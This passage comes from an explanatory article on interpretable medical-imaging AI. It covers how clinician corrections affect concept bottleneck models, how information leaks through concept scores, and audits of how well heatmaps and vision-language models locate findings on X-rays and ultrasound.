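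A wrong reference label can look much like a model error, even though the model's findings and rule may both be right. Researchers can check for this by finding out where the label came from. A label from a biopsy is probably right, but one from another reading of the same images may contain the same mistake they are trying to trace. Retraining on a wrong label would make the model worse.

### Errors in a model with several levels

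In a model with several levels, the faulty step is the one that turns correct inputs into a wrong output. A clinician can find it by starting at the wrong diagnosis and working down. If the findings are all correct, the error is in the step that computes the diagnosis from them. If a finding is wrong, the clinician checks what the model computed it from, and continues down toward the image until the inputs to a wrong output are correct.

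In the fetal-ultrasound model of Lin and colleagues, each step works from the output of the one before, so an error can be traced by correcting an earlier finding. In one image of a fetal head, the model failed to outline the posterior fossa, the space at the back of the skull that holds the cerebellum. It gave the structure a visibility score of 0.02 and misclassified the image. When an expert redrew the outline, the score rose to 0.92 and the model classified the image correctly.

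Changing the visibility score directly also fixed the classification, but it didn't show whether the outlining or the scoring had made the score wrong. Redrawing the outline showed that the outlining was at fault, because the scoring network produced a sensible value once it had the right region.

A low-level correction helps only if the model recomputes everything above it, which CHASE, the chest X-ray model with regions and findings, does not do. Lin and colleagues' model does, but its scoring network receives all the outlined regions together, and a property such as the symmetry of the head depends on several of them. Redrawing one structure could therefore change scores that the clinician had already accepted, so it makes sense to compare all the scores before and after. Later changes to the outline won't affect a score that the clinician has set by hand.

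Training each step separately on the expert's labels should also help with corrections, because a corrected outline or score resembles the inputs the next step learned from.

### Corrections on knee X-rays

A trace explains one patient's diagnosis. To find out how much corrections help in general, researchers replace scores across a whole test set and measure the change in accuracy. Koh and colleagues did this for 11,320 knee observations from 1,295 people. They first used separate validation images to rank the ten findings by how much correcting each one alone improved severity grading. They then corrected the findings in that order for every knee, using the dataset's labels.

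Correcting two findings using a radiologist's answers reduced the typical severity error from above 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3, and the average squared error by more than 40%. This is a large gain for two corrections, and far larger than the differences in accuracy between the bottleneck and the standard model.

The benefit of corrections depended on the training method. The independent bottleneck was slightly less accurate than the other two without corrections, but the most accurate once all ten findings were corrected. Its diagnosis predictor was trained on the radiologists' labels, which are what corrections supply, while the other two predictors were trained on the model's own scores.

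Koh and colleagues also trained a joint model that gave the findings very little weight (λ = 0.01 instead of 1). Correcting its findings made the severity error slightly worse. The diagnosis predictor had learned from scores that no longer closely matched the findings they were named after, so it did not use the true values correctly. Leakage can spoil corrections in this way. Anyone tracing errors in a joint model should therefore first check that corrections improve its accuracy.

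Good accuracy before correction doesn't guarantee that corrections will help much. When Koh and colleagues replaced the small neural network that predicts severity with a linear formula, the model's accuracy before correction stayed about the same, but corrections helped it less, for reasons they could not explain.

The knee task is probably a best case for corrections, because the findings nearly define the severity grade. Koh and colleagues also entered zeros for people who never had arthritis during the study, which may have helped. "Correcting" a score to one of these zeros can reveal that the person never had arthritis, which a radiologist couldn't know from a single X-ray.

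### Appendicitis in children

Correcting findings can improve a model's diagnosis less when the findings only partly determine it. *Interpretable and intervenable ultrasonography-based machine learning models for pediatric appendicitis* (Marcinkevičs, Reis Wolfertstetter and colleagues, 2023) used 1,709 ultrasound images from 579 children admitted to a German hospital with suspected appendicitis. The models score nine findings, including free fluid in the abdomen, inflamed surrounding tissue and a "target sign" (the layered look of an inflamed appendix in cross-section), and then predict the diagnosis.

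No single image shows all nine findings, so one design combines all of a child's images before scoring the findings. Another also learns unnamed features to make up for findings missing from the list, with a training penalty that discourages them from duplicating the named ones. The AUROC for appendicitis was 0.64 with a single image, 0.73 with several images, and 0.80 with several images and the unnamed features.

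Correcting randomly chosen findings raised the AUROC steadily, to a maximum of about 0.85 for all three designs. The third gained the least because it started at 0.80. Corrections also improved predictions of the choice between surgery and conservative treatment, and the single-image model overtook the others. Predictions of severity did not visibly improve. Marcinkevičs and colleagues suggest that variation between training runs may have hidden an improvement. The test set had only about 58 children. The vocabulary is also a likely cause, because severe cases are those with an abscess, gangrene or perforation, and the nine findings include none of these.

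The errors that remain at the ceiling of 0.85 must come from the other three sources, because all nine findings have already been corrected.

- The rule may be partly at fault, because the diagnosis predictor learned from the model's own scores and not from the doctors' readings.
- The vocabulary lacks the diameter of the appendix, an important sign. The researchers resized the images and discarded their scale, so the model could not have measured it anyway.
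- The reference label is a proxy for many of the children. Tissue confirmed the diagnosis only after surgery, and 345 of the 579 children had none. The researchers counted these children as having appendicitis if the appendix was at least 6 mm wide and one of two clinical scores was at least 4.

The last two problems are connected because the finding the model lacks helps define the label for 60% of the children. Two children whose appendixes measure 5 mm and 6 mm could have the same nine findings but different labels. If the model mislabeled one of them, a doctor tracing the error could have no incorrect finding to fix.

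Some missing information isn't in the images. In earlier work on an overlapping group of patients, the best predictor of treatment was tension in the abdominal muscles, which a doctor feels during an examination.

### How far to move a score

A clinician reports a finding as present or absent, but the model's input must be a number. The exact number hardly matters in the worked trace, because the soft minimum is fixed and any high value for washout would work. A diagnosis predictor trained on data can be much more sensitive to the number chosen.

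Bunnell, Glaser and colleagues, in *Learning a Clinically-Relevant Concept Bottleneck for Lesion Detection in Breast Ultrasound*, compared two ways of entering a correction. Their model scores five properties of a breast lesion (shape, orientation, margin, echo pattern and the appearance of the tissue behind it) as suspicious or not, and predicts cancer from the scores. When a score was on the wrong side of 0.5, they changed it to give the right answer a probability of either 0.51 or 0.99. The table gives the AUROC for cancer.

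| Diagnosis predictor | No correction | Corrected to 0.51 | Corrected to 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.863 | 0.885 | 0.839 |
| Nonlinear | 0.865 | 0.875 | 0.823 |
| Nonlinear, with a side channel | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.851 |

Small corrections improved the two strict bottleneck models, but large corrections towards the same right answers made all three models less accurate than they were with no correction. Bunnell and colleagues think this probably happened because the cancer predictor was trained mostly on moderate scores and rarely on values as extreme as 0.99.

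Mixing corrected and uncorrected scores may add to the problem. Suppose the model correctly rates one lesion's margin as suspicious, with a score of 0.7, and researchers leave that score alone. It misses a suspicious margin on a second lesion, so they change that score to 0.99. The second lesion then looks far more suspicious than the first, only because the model got it wrong. On the log-odds scale that networks often use internally, 0.99 is more than five times as far from the midpoint as 0.7.

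The small corrections didn't change the AUROC of the model with a side channel. Bunnell and colleagues conclude that the model uses the side channel instead of the named properties. But the large corrections lowered its AUROC, so it must use the properties to some extent.

In their bird experiment, Koh and colleagues set each corrected score to the 5th or 95th percentile of the training scores to avoid extreme values. This seems a better default than 0 or 1, which Marcinkevičs and colleagues' public web tool uses. But the tool also shows how the model scored each finding in its training patients, so a doctor can at least see whether a value is unusual.

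### Using corrections to retrain a model

If the same finding keeps causing errors, a developer may want to change the model instead of correcting the finding for each patient. *Beyond Explanation* (Thapa, Quest and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to automate such changes for existing image classifiers. The method maps a classifier's internal features to those of BioMedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and text, then adds a bottleneck of named concepts followed by a linear classifier.

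For each image the model gets wrong, a program ranks the concepts by how strongly the score for the correct diagnosis responds to them. It sets the top concept to 0 and then to 1, then tries all four combinations of the top two, all eight of the top three, and so on, until the prediction matches the known diagnosis. Trying up to five concepts takes at most 62 attempts. The altered concept scores and the correct diagnosis become a new training example, and the developers retrain only the final classifier.

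They tested the method on ovarian ultrasound with 34 concepts and on chest X-rays with 10.

| Test images | Accuracy before retraining | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Ovarian ultrasound, same source as training (164) | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| Ovarian ultrasound, different source (644) | 74.0% | 75.3% |
| Chest X-rays, five diagnoses | 57.0% | 59.0% |

On the second ultrasound set, the gain was about eight more correctly classified images, and the AUROC stayed at 0.839. On the chest X-rays, the AUROC rose from 0.84 to 0.90 for collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis) but fell from 0.83 to 0.80 for fluid in the lungs (oedema). Thapa and colleagues say the images they altered for retraining were held out, but don't make clear whether they were separate from the test images. If the two sets overlap, the true gains are smaller.

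Unlike the tracing procedure, the search accepts any values that produce the right diagnosis, even if they don't match the image. It could correct a missed carcinoma by adding a capsule that isn't there, and retraining would then make the classifier rely more on capsules. The search also stops only once the classifier gets the altered example right, so retraining on these examples mostly strengthens existing weights, which may be why the gains are small.

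Thapa and colleagues use the changes to separate "causal" concepts from spurious ones, such as traces of a particular scanner or text printed on the image. If a change flips the prediction, the classifier relies on that concept. But because the patient hasn't changed, this doesn't show that the concept is a sign of the disease, let alone a cause of it. A scanner label could flip predictions as easily as a solid mass, so deciding which is spurious takes medical knowledge. The team asked clinical experts to review the concepts and changes, but they illustrate this review with cases and give no agreement figures.

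### Correctors who are unsure or wrong

The accuracy gains on knees, appendicitis and breast lesions all come from tests with a simulated expert. A program looked up the recorded label and entered it, so the corrections involved no hesitation, were always right by the dataset's standard, and always matched the judgement of the people who had labelled the training images.

Corrections from real clinicians can introduce errors. Suppose a model reads washout correctly in 80% of lesions and a radiologist in 90%, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on about 26 of every 100 lesions. The radiologist will be right about 18 of these and wrong about 8, so correcting every disagreement fixes 18 readings and introduces 8 errors. If the model is also right 90% of the time, they will disagree on about 18 lesions, and the corrections will introduce as many errors as they fix. As models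 get better at reading findings, a disagreement becomes more a reason to look at the image again than to overrule the model.

A clinician may also be unsure. Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, let the corrector enter a probability instead of a yes or no. In their medical test, the model used 13 labels on a chest X-ray, such as a fracture or a lung lesion, to predict a fourteenth, "No Finding". They simulated doubt by softening the corrector's values. Even mild doubt made corrections considerably less effective for both concept bottleneck models and concept embedding models. Training on softened labels recovered some of the benefit, even when the amount of doubt in training differed from the corrector's. Too much softening in training did harm.

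This doubt is simulated and spread evenly over all the findings, whereas a radiologist is likely to be sure about a fracture and unsure about a faint opacity. The chest X-ray dataset does mark some labels as uncertain, but Collins and colleagues point out that the mark may reflect difficulty extracting the label from the report rather than the doctor's own doubt. To study real human uncertainty, they used bird photographs whose annotators had marked their answers as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". Someone then has to decide what probability "probably" stands for, and that choice affects the model's accuracy.

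In the liver example, the diagnosis can depend on such conventions. If the radiologist in the worked trace is unsure about washout and enters 0.5, the carcinoma score is 0.54, just above the threshold. Counting washout as absent, as LI-RADS requires, would leave the lesion undiagnosed.

A more realistic test would take the corrections from a different clinician than the one who labelled the training images. Bunnell and colleagues already have most of what this test requires. A second radiologist read 900 of their images, and both radiologists outlined the same lesion in 620 cases, but the corrections came from the first radiologist, whose labels had also trained the model. Repeating the experiment with the second radiologist's readings, on lesions kept out of training, would show how much of the gain from 0.863 to 0.885 remains when the clinician correcting the model may disagree with the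 one who labelled its training images.

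## When a finding's score carries more than the finding

One of Koh and colleagues' knee models got slightly worse when they corrected its findings, because its scores no longer closely matched the findings they were named after. Even in a model that reads every finding correctly, a score can carry extra information about the diagnosis, which is called leakage. A continuous score for "opacity" shows whether the model detects an opacity, but small shifts up or down can also signal the diagnosis. When they do, the printed findings only partly explain the diagnosis.

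### How a score can signal a diagnosis

Suppose a model gives each chest X-ray an opacity score between 0 and 1, treats a score above 0.5 as "present", and predicts pneumonia from the score alone. In an invented group of 100 patients, 50 have an opacity and 50 have pneumonia.

| Opacity on the image | Pneumonia | Patients | Opacity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Yes | 40 | 0.95 |
| Present | No | 10 | 0.75 |
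| Absent | Yes | 10 | 0.25 |
| Absent | No | 40 | 0.05 |

The model correctly identifies whether there is an opacity in all 100 patients, so a radiologist who checks the finding has nothing to correct. Knowing only whether there is an opacity would give the right diagnosis in 80 patients, but the score gives it in all 100. The extra information could come from another sign of pneumonia or from a label that appears only on bedside X-rays. If the radiologist confirms an opacity by changing its score from 0.75 to 0.95, the diagnosis switches to pneumonia, even though the model had already identified the opacity.

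Joint training minimises the diagnosis error plus λ times the concept error, so it can favour such shifts. With the usual logarithmic penalty, moving 20 patients' scores from 0.95 to 0.75 or from 0.05 to 0.25 raises the average concept error by about 0.05. Being certain of the diagnosis instead of 80% sure lowers the diagnosis error by about 0.50. The shift therefore lowers the total error unless λ is above roughly 10. The diagnosis predictor also has to be flexible enough to use the code. A linear one could not, because the diagnoses alternate between no pneumonia and pneumonia as the score rises.

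Two papers from 2021 first drew attention to the problem, according to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026). Margeloiu and colleagues used heatmaps to show that a model can predict a concept accurately without relying only on that concept's image features. Mahinpei and colleagues showed that continuous scores let the final predictor use information about other concepts or the label.

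*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) shows that leakage grows as λ falls. In its artificial task, the label is positive if either of two concepts is present. At λ = 1, the scores for the first concept also varied with the second concept and with the label. At λ = 0.01, these scores followed the label more closely than the concept they were supposed to measure.

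Leakage can improve a model's predictions more when its vocabulary of findings is incomplete. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from biopsy findings such as tumour grade. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which the listed findings don't cover, so the model may learn to encode clues about spread in the grade score. A doctor who corrects the grade would then also change the model's information about spread.

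### Two measures of leakage

Both current measures use mutual information. Let Ĉ_i be the model's score for finding i, C_i the true value, and Y the diagnosis. Written as plain differences, the measures are

concept-task leakage = I(Ĉ_i; Y) − I(C_i; Y)

inter-concept leakage = I(Ĉ_i; C_j) − I(C_i; C_j)

Concept-task leakage is the information that a finding's score carries about the diagnosis beyond what the true finding carries. Inter-concept leakage is the score's excess information about another finding, j. Both measures use the true finding as a baseline because a real opacity is informative about pneumonia, and a model should not be penalized for that.

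In the pneumonia example, yes and no are equally likely, so the diagnosis carries 1 bit of information. The true opacity label provides 0.28 bits of that and the score provides all of it, so concept-task leakage is the difference, 0.72 bits.

To illustrate inter-concept leakage, suppose the small shifts signal a pleural effusion instead, and that half the patients with an opacity and half of those without one have an effusion. The two true findings are then independent, but the effusion can be read exactly from the opacity score, so the leakage is 1 bit. This would undermine corrections, because a radiologist could overwrite the effusion score and the model's original reading of the effusion would remain in the opacity score.

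A score can have zero concept-task leakage without measuring the finding it is named after. Suppose the "opacity" score ignores opacities and records only whether the X-ray was taken at the bedside, and that this predicts pneumonia correctly 80% of the time, as the true presence of an opacity does. The score and the true finding then each carry 0.28 bits of information about the diagnosis, so the leakage, which is the difference between these amounts, is zero.

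A measure from Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, would detect this. They calculate

I(Y; Ĉ | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | Ĉ, C),

where H is the uncertainty that remains about the diagnosis. The formula asks how much the scores add for someone who already knows the true findings. If the bedside score and the true opacity make independent mistakes about pneumonia, it gives about 0.18 bits.

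Researchers have to estimate these quantities. Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true concepts and the scores, then compare their errors. On artificial data with known amounts of leakage, the estimates mostly rose and fell as they should. A few were negative, which is impossible for true leakage, and the results depended on the type of classifier.

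### Leakage values for invented robots

Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, created a benchmark in which they know exactly what the concept list lacks. Models sort cartoon robots into two types by body parts such as ears, antennae and feet. Whether the feet are pointed or flat matters most. Feet come in ten shapes, but the training images and the concept list include only six, so the concepts cannot describe the feet of 40% of the test robots.

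The table covers four designs. The concept embedding model and the probabilistic bottleneck both represent each concept by a vector. The energy-based bottleneck predicts the robot's type from the image until someone corrects a concept, then predicts it from the concepts. The last column comes from a separate test, which replaced some of each model's scores with the model's own yes-or-no answers. For example, a score of 0.8 for antennae became "present".

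| Design | Concept-task leakage | Inter-concept leakage | Accuracy change with own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 | 0.0 points |
| Concept embedding model | 0.0982 | 0.0240 | −18.0 points |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.1084 | 0.0414 | −17.7 points |
| Energy-based bottleneck | 0.0017 | 0.0000 | −6.0 points |

The leakage values come from one training run, so the small gap between the two highest may be due to chance. The accuracy changes are averages over the robots selected for replacement.

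The energy-based bottleneck has a leakage score near zero because it predicts the type directly from the image, so training gains little from encoding extra information in the concept scores. This hardly makes its explanation more complete, because before any correction the prediction does not depend on the concept scores at all. A low leakage score is therefore reassuring only if the diagnosis depends on the concept scores.

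The standard bottleneck has the opposite pattern. Its scores contain some extra information about the robot's type, but replacing them with yes-or-no answers did not change its accuracy, so its final predictor apparently did not use that information. Skirzyński and colleagues had trained that predictor on the true yes-or-no values. The replacement test usefully complements the two measures because it shows whether a model depends on differences in its scores that a yes-or-no answer would remove.

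For concepts that software chose or labelled, a bottleneck lost 5 to 11 points when its own answers replaced its concept scores, and 5 to 15 when the true answers did. Corrections from even a perfect expert would therefore have made it worse. Skirzyński and colleagues attribute this to leakage, extra information in the scores that any replacement erases. But they also set the replacement scores near the extremes of the training range. In the breast ultrasound experiment of Bunnell and colleagues, extreme values reduced accuracy even when they were correct, so they could also explain some of the loss here.

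### Evidence from medical images

Skirzyński and colleagues repeated the correction test on Derm7pt, a collection of skin-lesion images in which clinicians labelled seven findings. They compared a bottleneck trained on the clinicians' labels with one trained on automatic labels from CLIP, the model that matches images with text. The table gives accuracy as a program corrected more findings.

| Training labels | No correction | Up to 1 | Up to 2 | Up to 5 | All |
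|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 69.0% | 72.5% | 73.6% | 83.8% | 83.8% |
| CLIP | 69.7% | 62.4% | 60.0% | 60.2% | 68.8% |

The two models are equally accurate before correction, but only the one trained on clinicians' labels benefits from a clinician's input. Leakage could explain the difference. However, the other model did worst when the program had corrected only some findings, which suggests that mixing corrected and uncorrected scores also reduced its accuracy.

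This is indirect evidence, since Skirzyński and colleagues calculated the two leakage measures only for the robots. Makonnen and colleagues left real datasets to future work. Wang and colleagues' estimates for their brain-tumour model were impossibly high and did not subtract the information that the true findings carry. So none of these studies provides a usable leakage value for a medical imaging model. Calculating one would require a test set with clinicians' labels for each finding, and several of the datasets in earlier sections already have these labels.

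### Yes-or-no scores, separate training and fixed rules

The simplest remedy is to round every score to yes or no before passing it to the diagnosis predictor. In the pneumonia example, this removes all the leakage, and the model diagnoses 80 patients correctly instead of 100. Rounding also discards legitimate uncertainty about a finding, because a faint opacity that scores 0.55 becomes the same input as an obvious one.

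Researchers disagree about whether rounding scores to yes or no is enough to prevent leakage. Parisini and colleagues state that a model with yes-or-no scores and independent training cannot leak, by definition. Makonnen and colleagues cite Mahinpei and colleagues' finding that yes-or-no concepts still leak, though less than continuous ones. Both can be true if the second statement covers models whose concept predictor also learns from the diagnosis. This joint training can change a "no" for opacity to a false "yes" wherever that improves the diagnosis. Ten yes-or-no findings can form 1,024 patterns, which is more than enough to encode information beyond the findings themselves.

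Independent training prevents the concept and diagnosis predictors from jointly learning to encode extra information in the scores. Sequential training gives less protection, because the diagnosis predictor can learn to use any pattern already in the scores. Even with independent training, the concept predictor's mistakes can carry information about the diagnosis. If it tends to report nonexistent opacities on bedside X-rays, and bedside patients have more pneumonia, those false opacities will often lead to a correct diagnosis.

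A fixed composition rule, such as Hou and colleagues' soft minimum, can't learn to decode extra information hidden in the findings' scores. But the diagnosis can still get into the scores through the training labels, as it may have with Hou and colleagues' capsule maps. Neither leakage measure would detect this if researchers used the same labels as ground truth, because those labels already contain the diagnosis. To detect it, researchers would need labels from clinicians who judged each finding on the image.

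Skirzyński and colleagues also tested a fixed rule on sudoku boards, which are valid only if 27 conditions all hold. When they deliberately mislabelled up to 30% of the training boards, a bottleneck with the true rule built in lost no accuracy, while one that learned its rule lost about 5 points and an ordinary network lost about 20. But with so many conditions, small errors in reading each one add up. When blurrier images lowered accuracy on individual conditions from 97.5% to 92.3%, the share of boards with at least one wrong condition rose from 25% to 59%.

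A mistaken constraint can do harm that an accuracy test misses. In the robot task, knees count slightly against one of the types, but the concept predictor could only guess whether a robot had them. Skirzyński and colleagues imposed a plausible but wrong constraint that made the model ignore knees. The model became more accurate before any concepts were corrected, but the gain from correcting all of them fell from about 8 points to 1 or 2. Someone who compared only the uncorrected models would have chosen the worse one for use with an expert.

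### Separate concepts at each branch of a tree

Leakage can also spread over a whole vocabulary. CLIP represents an image as a list of d numbers, z, and a phrase as another list of the same length. A concept's score is the dot product of the two lists. If the phrases' lists are the rows of a matrix C, the scores are s = Cz. If there are d phrases and their lists are linearly independent, C has an inverse, so any weighted sum w·z equals (wC⁻¹)·s, a weighted sum of the scores. A linear classifier given the scores can therefore do as well as one given z, even if the phrases are meaningless.

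In *Concept Flow Models*, Wang and Paschke (2026) try to limit this by arranging classes, such as diseases, in a tree. For liver lesions, the first branching point might separate benign from malignant lesions, and a later one might separate hepatocellular carcinoma from metastasis. Each branching point uses its own small set of concepts to give a probability for each branch. The model multiplies the probabilities along the path to a class and adjusts the result with a learned factor.

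Wang and Paschke state a proposition about how many random concepts it would take to rebuild the labels, assuming that a linear classifier could separate all the classes using z. A flat model then needs a number of random concepts proportional to d. In a tree with m branching points, each point needs that many of its own, so the total is proportional to md. With d = 512 and four branching points, the tree needs on the order of 2,000 random concepts, compared with 500 for a flat model. They reason that each branching point involves a different separation problem and so needs its own concepts, but they do not print a proof.

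They tested this on ten classes of everyday images, using random dictionary words as concepts and a tree with four branching points.

| Random concepts in total | Accuracy, flat model | Accuracy, tree |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 72.0% | 41.9% |
| 64 | 89.8% | 76.0% |
| 128 | 91.3% | 86.3% |
| 512 | 92.6% | 90.4% |

The tree clearly makes random concepts less useful when there are few of them. Most of this effect is gone by 512 concepts, well below the number the proposition suggests, because a model can be fairly accurate without separating the classes perfectly. With 60 meaningful concepts, the tree was about as accurate as flat models (91.6% against 90.9% and 91.2%), so the structure did not reduce accuracy here.

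The proposition doesn't cover the pneumonia example. In Wang and Paschke's model, the phrases and the image encoder are fixed, so training cannot change a score. In a model that learns its concept predictor, a single score can encode the whole diagnosis, and adding branching points doesn't prevent this. The tree also sends each image towards one class, which doesn't suit a patient with both pneumonia and heart failure.

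A tree also does not guarantee that its concepts are visible in the image. For a photograph of a weightlifter doing a "clean and jerk", one of the highest-scoring concepts was "child-sized cleaning tool". Wang and Paschke expect such mismatches to be worse in specialised fields such as medical imaging, where they have not tested the model.

### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake, because the lists of findings used in practice are nearly always incomplete. If the listed findings don't determine the diagnosis, a model restricted to them will make errors it could otherwise avoid. Few hospitals would accept a much less accurate model to get explanations without leakage.

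The paper instead proposes "benign leakage", in which the extra information makes up for missing concepts without interfering with corrections. Let R be the part of the model's internal values that a correction does not change. The first condition is I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C), so R captures everything in the image X that is relevant to the label and missing from the concepts. The second is that each concept's own information stays in the part that a correction replaces.

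To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training penalty for errors that remain after setting every concept to its true value. The lowest such error a model can reach is H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C). Training can't change the first term, so it can lower this minimum only by putting more of the information about Y that C lacks into R.

The main test used photographs of 200 bird species and only 22 of the usual 112 concepts. One model had the 22 concepts plus 500 unnamed values, and the other was an independently trained bottleneck with only the concepts. The first identified 73.3% of the birds and the second 47.6%. They predicted the concepts about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.937 and 0.939. The first model, though leaky, also responded well to corrections, but without the added penalty, correcting it hardly helped. This is good evidence that a leaky model can still be accurate and respond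 well to corrections.

It is weaker evidence that the explanation still holds. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that the five largest weights for each species were nearly the same in both models, with an average overlap of 4.3 out of 5. But 500 small weights can together matter more than five large ones. The accuracy gap also means the leaky model correctly identified at least a quarter of the birds the strict one got wrong, in most cases probably because of the unnamed values.

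Extra information may also fail on unfamiliar cases. In the robot benchmark, the concept embedding model's vectors encoded the shape of feet that were absent from training. A probe fitted to robots with those feet distinguished pointed from flat feet with 99% accuracy, but probes fitted to the training robots reached only 30% to 90%. The model's predictions also made little use of the information. Even with every listed concept corrected, none of the four designs beat an ordinary image classifier.

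Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a model with an incomplete vocabulary can't fully explain its predictions even without leakage. I think this conflates two kinds of incompleteness. A strict bottleneck with yes-or-no scores may leave out important facts about the patient, but its scores and rule fully explain how the model reached its prediction. With leakage, the explanation also leaves out part of how the model reached its prediction.

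A radiologist would notice the difference when a correction has no effect. Suppose a leaky model diagnoses the 15 mm liver lesion as hepatocellular carcinoma, and the diagnosis stays the same after the radiologist removes a false washout. The unnamed values may reflect a real sign that the vocabulary lacks, or the brand of scanner. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts are a legitimate concern but sets them aside as a problem of neural networks in general. Anyone checking a medical model still has to rule them out, and can't use the listed findings to do so.

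If the unnamed values are in a separate part of the model, developers could at least show how much they matter. They could compute the diagnosis a second time with those values set to their averages and print both results. If the carcinoma probability fell from 90% to 40%, the radiologist would see that the four findings explain less than half of the model's confidence.

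## Is the finding where the model says it is?

A score named "washout" may carry other information, so it helps to know which part of the image it came from. Many models can produce a map showing this for each finding, and researchers compare the map with the region a radiologist marked. If a map for "opacity" peaks on a pacemaker, the score may not measure opacity.

### Measuring overlap

Suppose a radiologist's outline of a lung nodule covers 40 pixels, the model marks 60, and the two share 30. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the shared area by the total area they cover, which gives 30/(40 + 60 − 30) = 0.43. Dice divides twice the shared area by the sum of the two areas, which gives 60/(40 + 60) = 0.60. Because Dice = 2·IoU/(1 + IoU), Dice is higher than IoU for any partial overlap, so comparing a Dice score from one paper with an IoU from another favors the model scored with Dice.

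Both measures depend heavily on size. A box ρ times as large as the radiologist's can't have an IoU above 1/ρ, however well centred it is. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (Qiu, 2026) examined class activation mapping, a common way of making heatmaps from an ordinary classifier, and found that the median box was 5.92 times as large as the radiologist's, which caps its IoU at 0.17. Dividing the shared area by the model's area alone favours regions that are too small, since a single pixel inside the outline scores 1.

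Papers also use the names of these metrics loosely. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026), on a chest X-ray system in Thailand, reports that its heatmaps found 83% of nodules at an IoU of 0.5, but that on average only 13% of the heatmap's area lay on the nodule. A heatmap's IoU can't exceed the share of its area that lies on the nodule, so the 83% was probably calculated with a looser measure.

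A simpler test is whether the heatmap's hottest point falls inside the outline. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), the hottest point fell inside for 57.5% of 520 findings with a convolutional network and 38.1% with a vision transformer. Radiologists who each marked one representative point placed it inside the outline for 88.8%. On a larger set of 827 findings, the convolutional network's rate was 54.1% overall and 68.7% for the findings it had flagged. The transformer's rate was lower for the findings it had flagged, at 15.1% compared with 36.8% overall. A misplaced heatmap from the transformer is therefore poor evidence that the finding is absent.

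The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, argues that Dice and IoU are the wrong measures for attention maps, because a model can attend to the right region without tracing the lesion's edge. That is fair, but a model can also pass a looser test more easily by guessing a likely location.

### How far a fixed guess gets

An enlarged heart is always in roughly the same place, so a box in the middle of the chest will usually hit it. Qiu controls for this by comparing the model's box with three others of the same size. One is shifted from the model's position, one is placed at random, and one is fixed at the centre of the image. For each finding, the model's box has to beat the best of the three.

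One of these controls located the enlarged heart on every image under a lenient definition of a hit. Two standard heatmap methods beat the controls on only two to four of the other seven findings in ChestX-ray14, a large public dataset, and on two of eight in CheXlocalize, a set of X-rays with radiologists' outlines. Three radiologists beat the controls on four to seven findings, so the test can be passed, but failing it on one finding proves little.

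Models that answer questions about medical images also have difficulty locating findings. *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?* (2026) reports that the average overlap (IoU) between predicted and reference boxes was 0.05 to 0.24 for seven systems, compared with 0.10 for a box at the image centre. When the researchers trained another model on answers alone, it stopped producing usable boxes in all 418 test cases. Adding a few location examples to the training raised its IoU to 0.36 without making its answers less accurate. A model can evidently learn to answer questions about an image without learning to locate the findings.

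In *Beyond Diagnosis*, Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5 located findings on chest X-rays with 49.7% accuracy, compared with 80.1% for radiologists. Most such errors are hard to see without a reference outline, but some are easy to see. In one of the paper's cases, GPT-5 placed a collapsed lung on the patient's shoulder.

### The MICCAI 2026 audit

Researchers at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad used a more demanding control in their audit of four vision-language models: MAIRA-2, MedGemma-4B, LLaVA-Med-1.5 and LLaVA-1.5. MICCAI 2026, a conference on medical image computing, accepted the audit. The researchers compared the models' heatmaps with radiologists' markings in three public datasets and an extra group of patients with pneumothorax. MAIRA-2's heatmaps overlapped most with the markings, followed by MedGemma's, according to the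 Russian news report *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* (2026).

On typical cases, however, the heatmaps were no more accurate than anatomical templates built from averaged data. These templates are the same for every patient. A template for fluid around the lungs, for example, might highlight the lung bases.

This doesn't prove that the models ignored the image. When a finding is in its usual place, a model that has found it will agree with a template that uses no information about the patient, so the overlap score can't distinguish them. The difference shows up in atypical cases, where MAIRA-2 and MedGemma did locate findings from the image. Overlap results for medical models should include a separate row for atypical cases, because typical cases will usually outnumber them and dominate the average.

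The team also found that removing diagnostic information made localisation worse. The principal investigator, Syed Faizan, suggested to The New Indian Express that the models may diagnose first and then use the diagnosis to place the heatmap. That would explain the template result. But a radiologist also searches better when told what to look for, so the drop in localisation alone doesn't show that the models work this way.

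Two radiologists then rated heatmaps from 124 cases and preferred MedGemma's to MAIRA-2's, even though MAIRA-2 had scored higher on overlap. The researchers think a broader heatmap may be more useful because radiologists want to see the tissue around an abnormality to judge its extent. A broad heatmap is also harder to fault. With only two raters, the preference may not hold for other radiologists, but it is a good reason not to treat overlap as a measure of usefulness.

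*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) reports worse results for MedGemma. On 637 X-rays, the model's attention covered the true box less (0.037) than a shifted box (0.042) or a random box far away (0.052). On CheXlocalize, the hottest point of the raw attention map fell inside the radiologist's outline in 7.2% of cases before fine-tuning and 42.9% after it, while combining attention with gradients gave 44% to 51%. A location score therefore depends on both the model and the method used to make the map. Two ordinary chest X-ray classifiers clearly beat shuffled maps in the same tests, so the X-rays and the measures do not explain MedGemma's poor results.

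### Where the reference outlines come from

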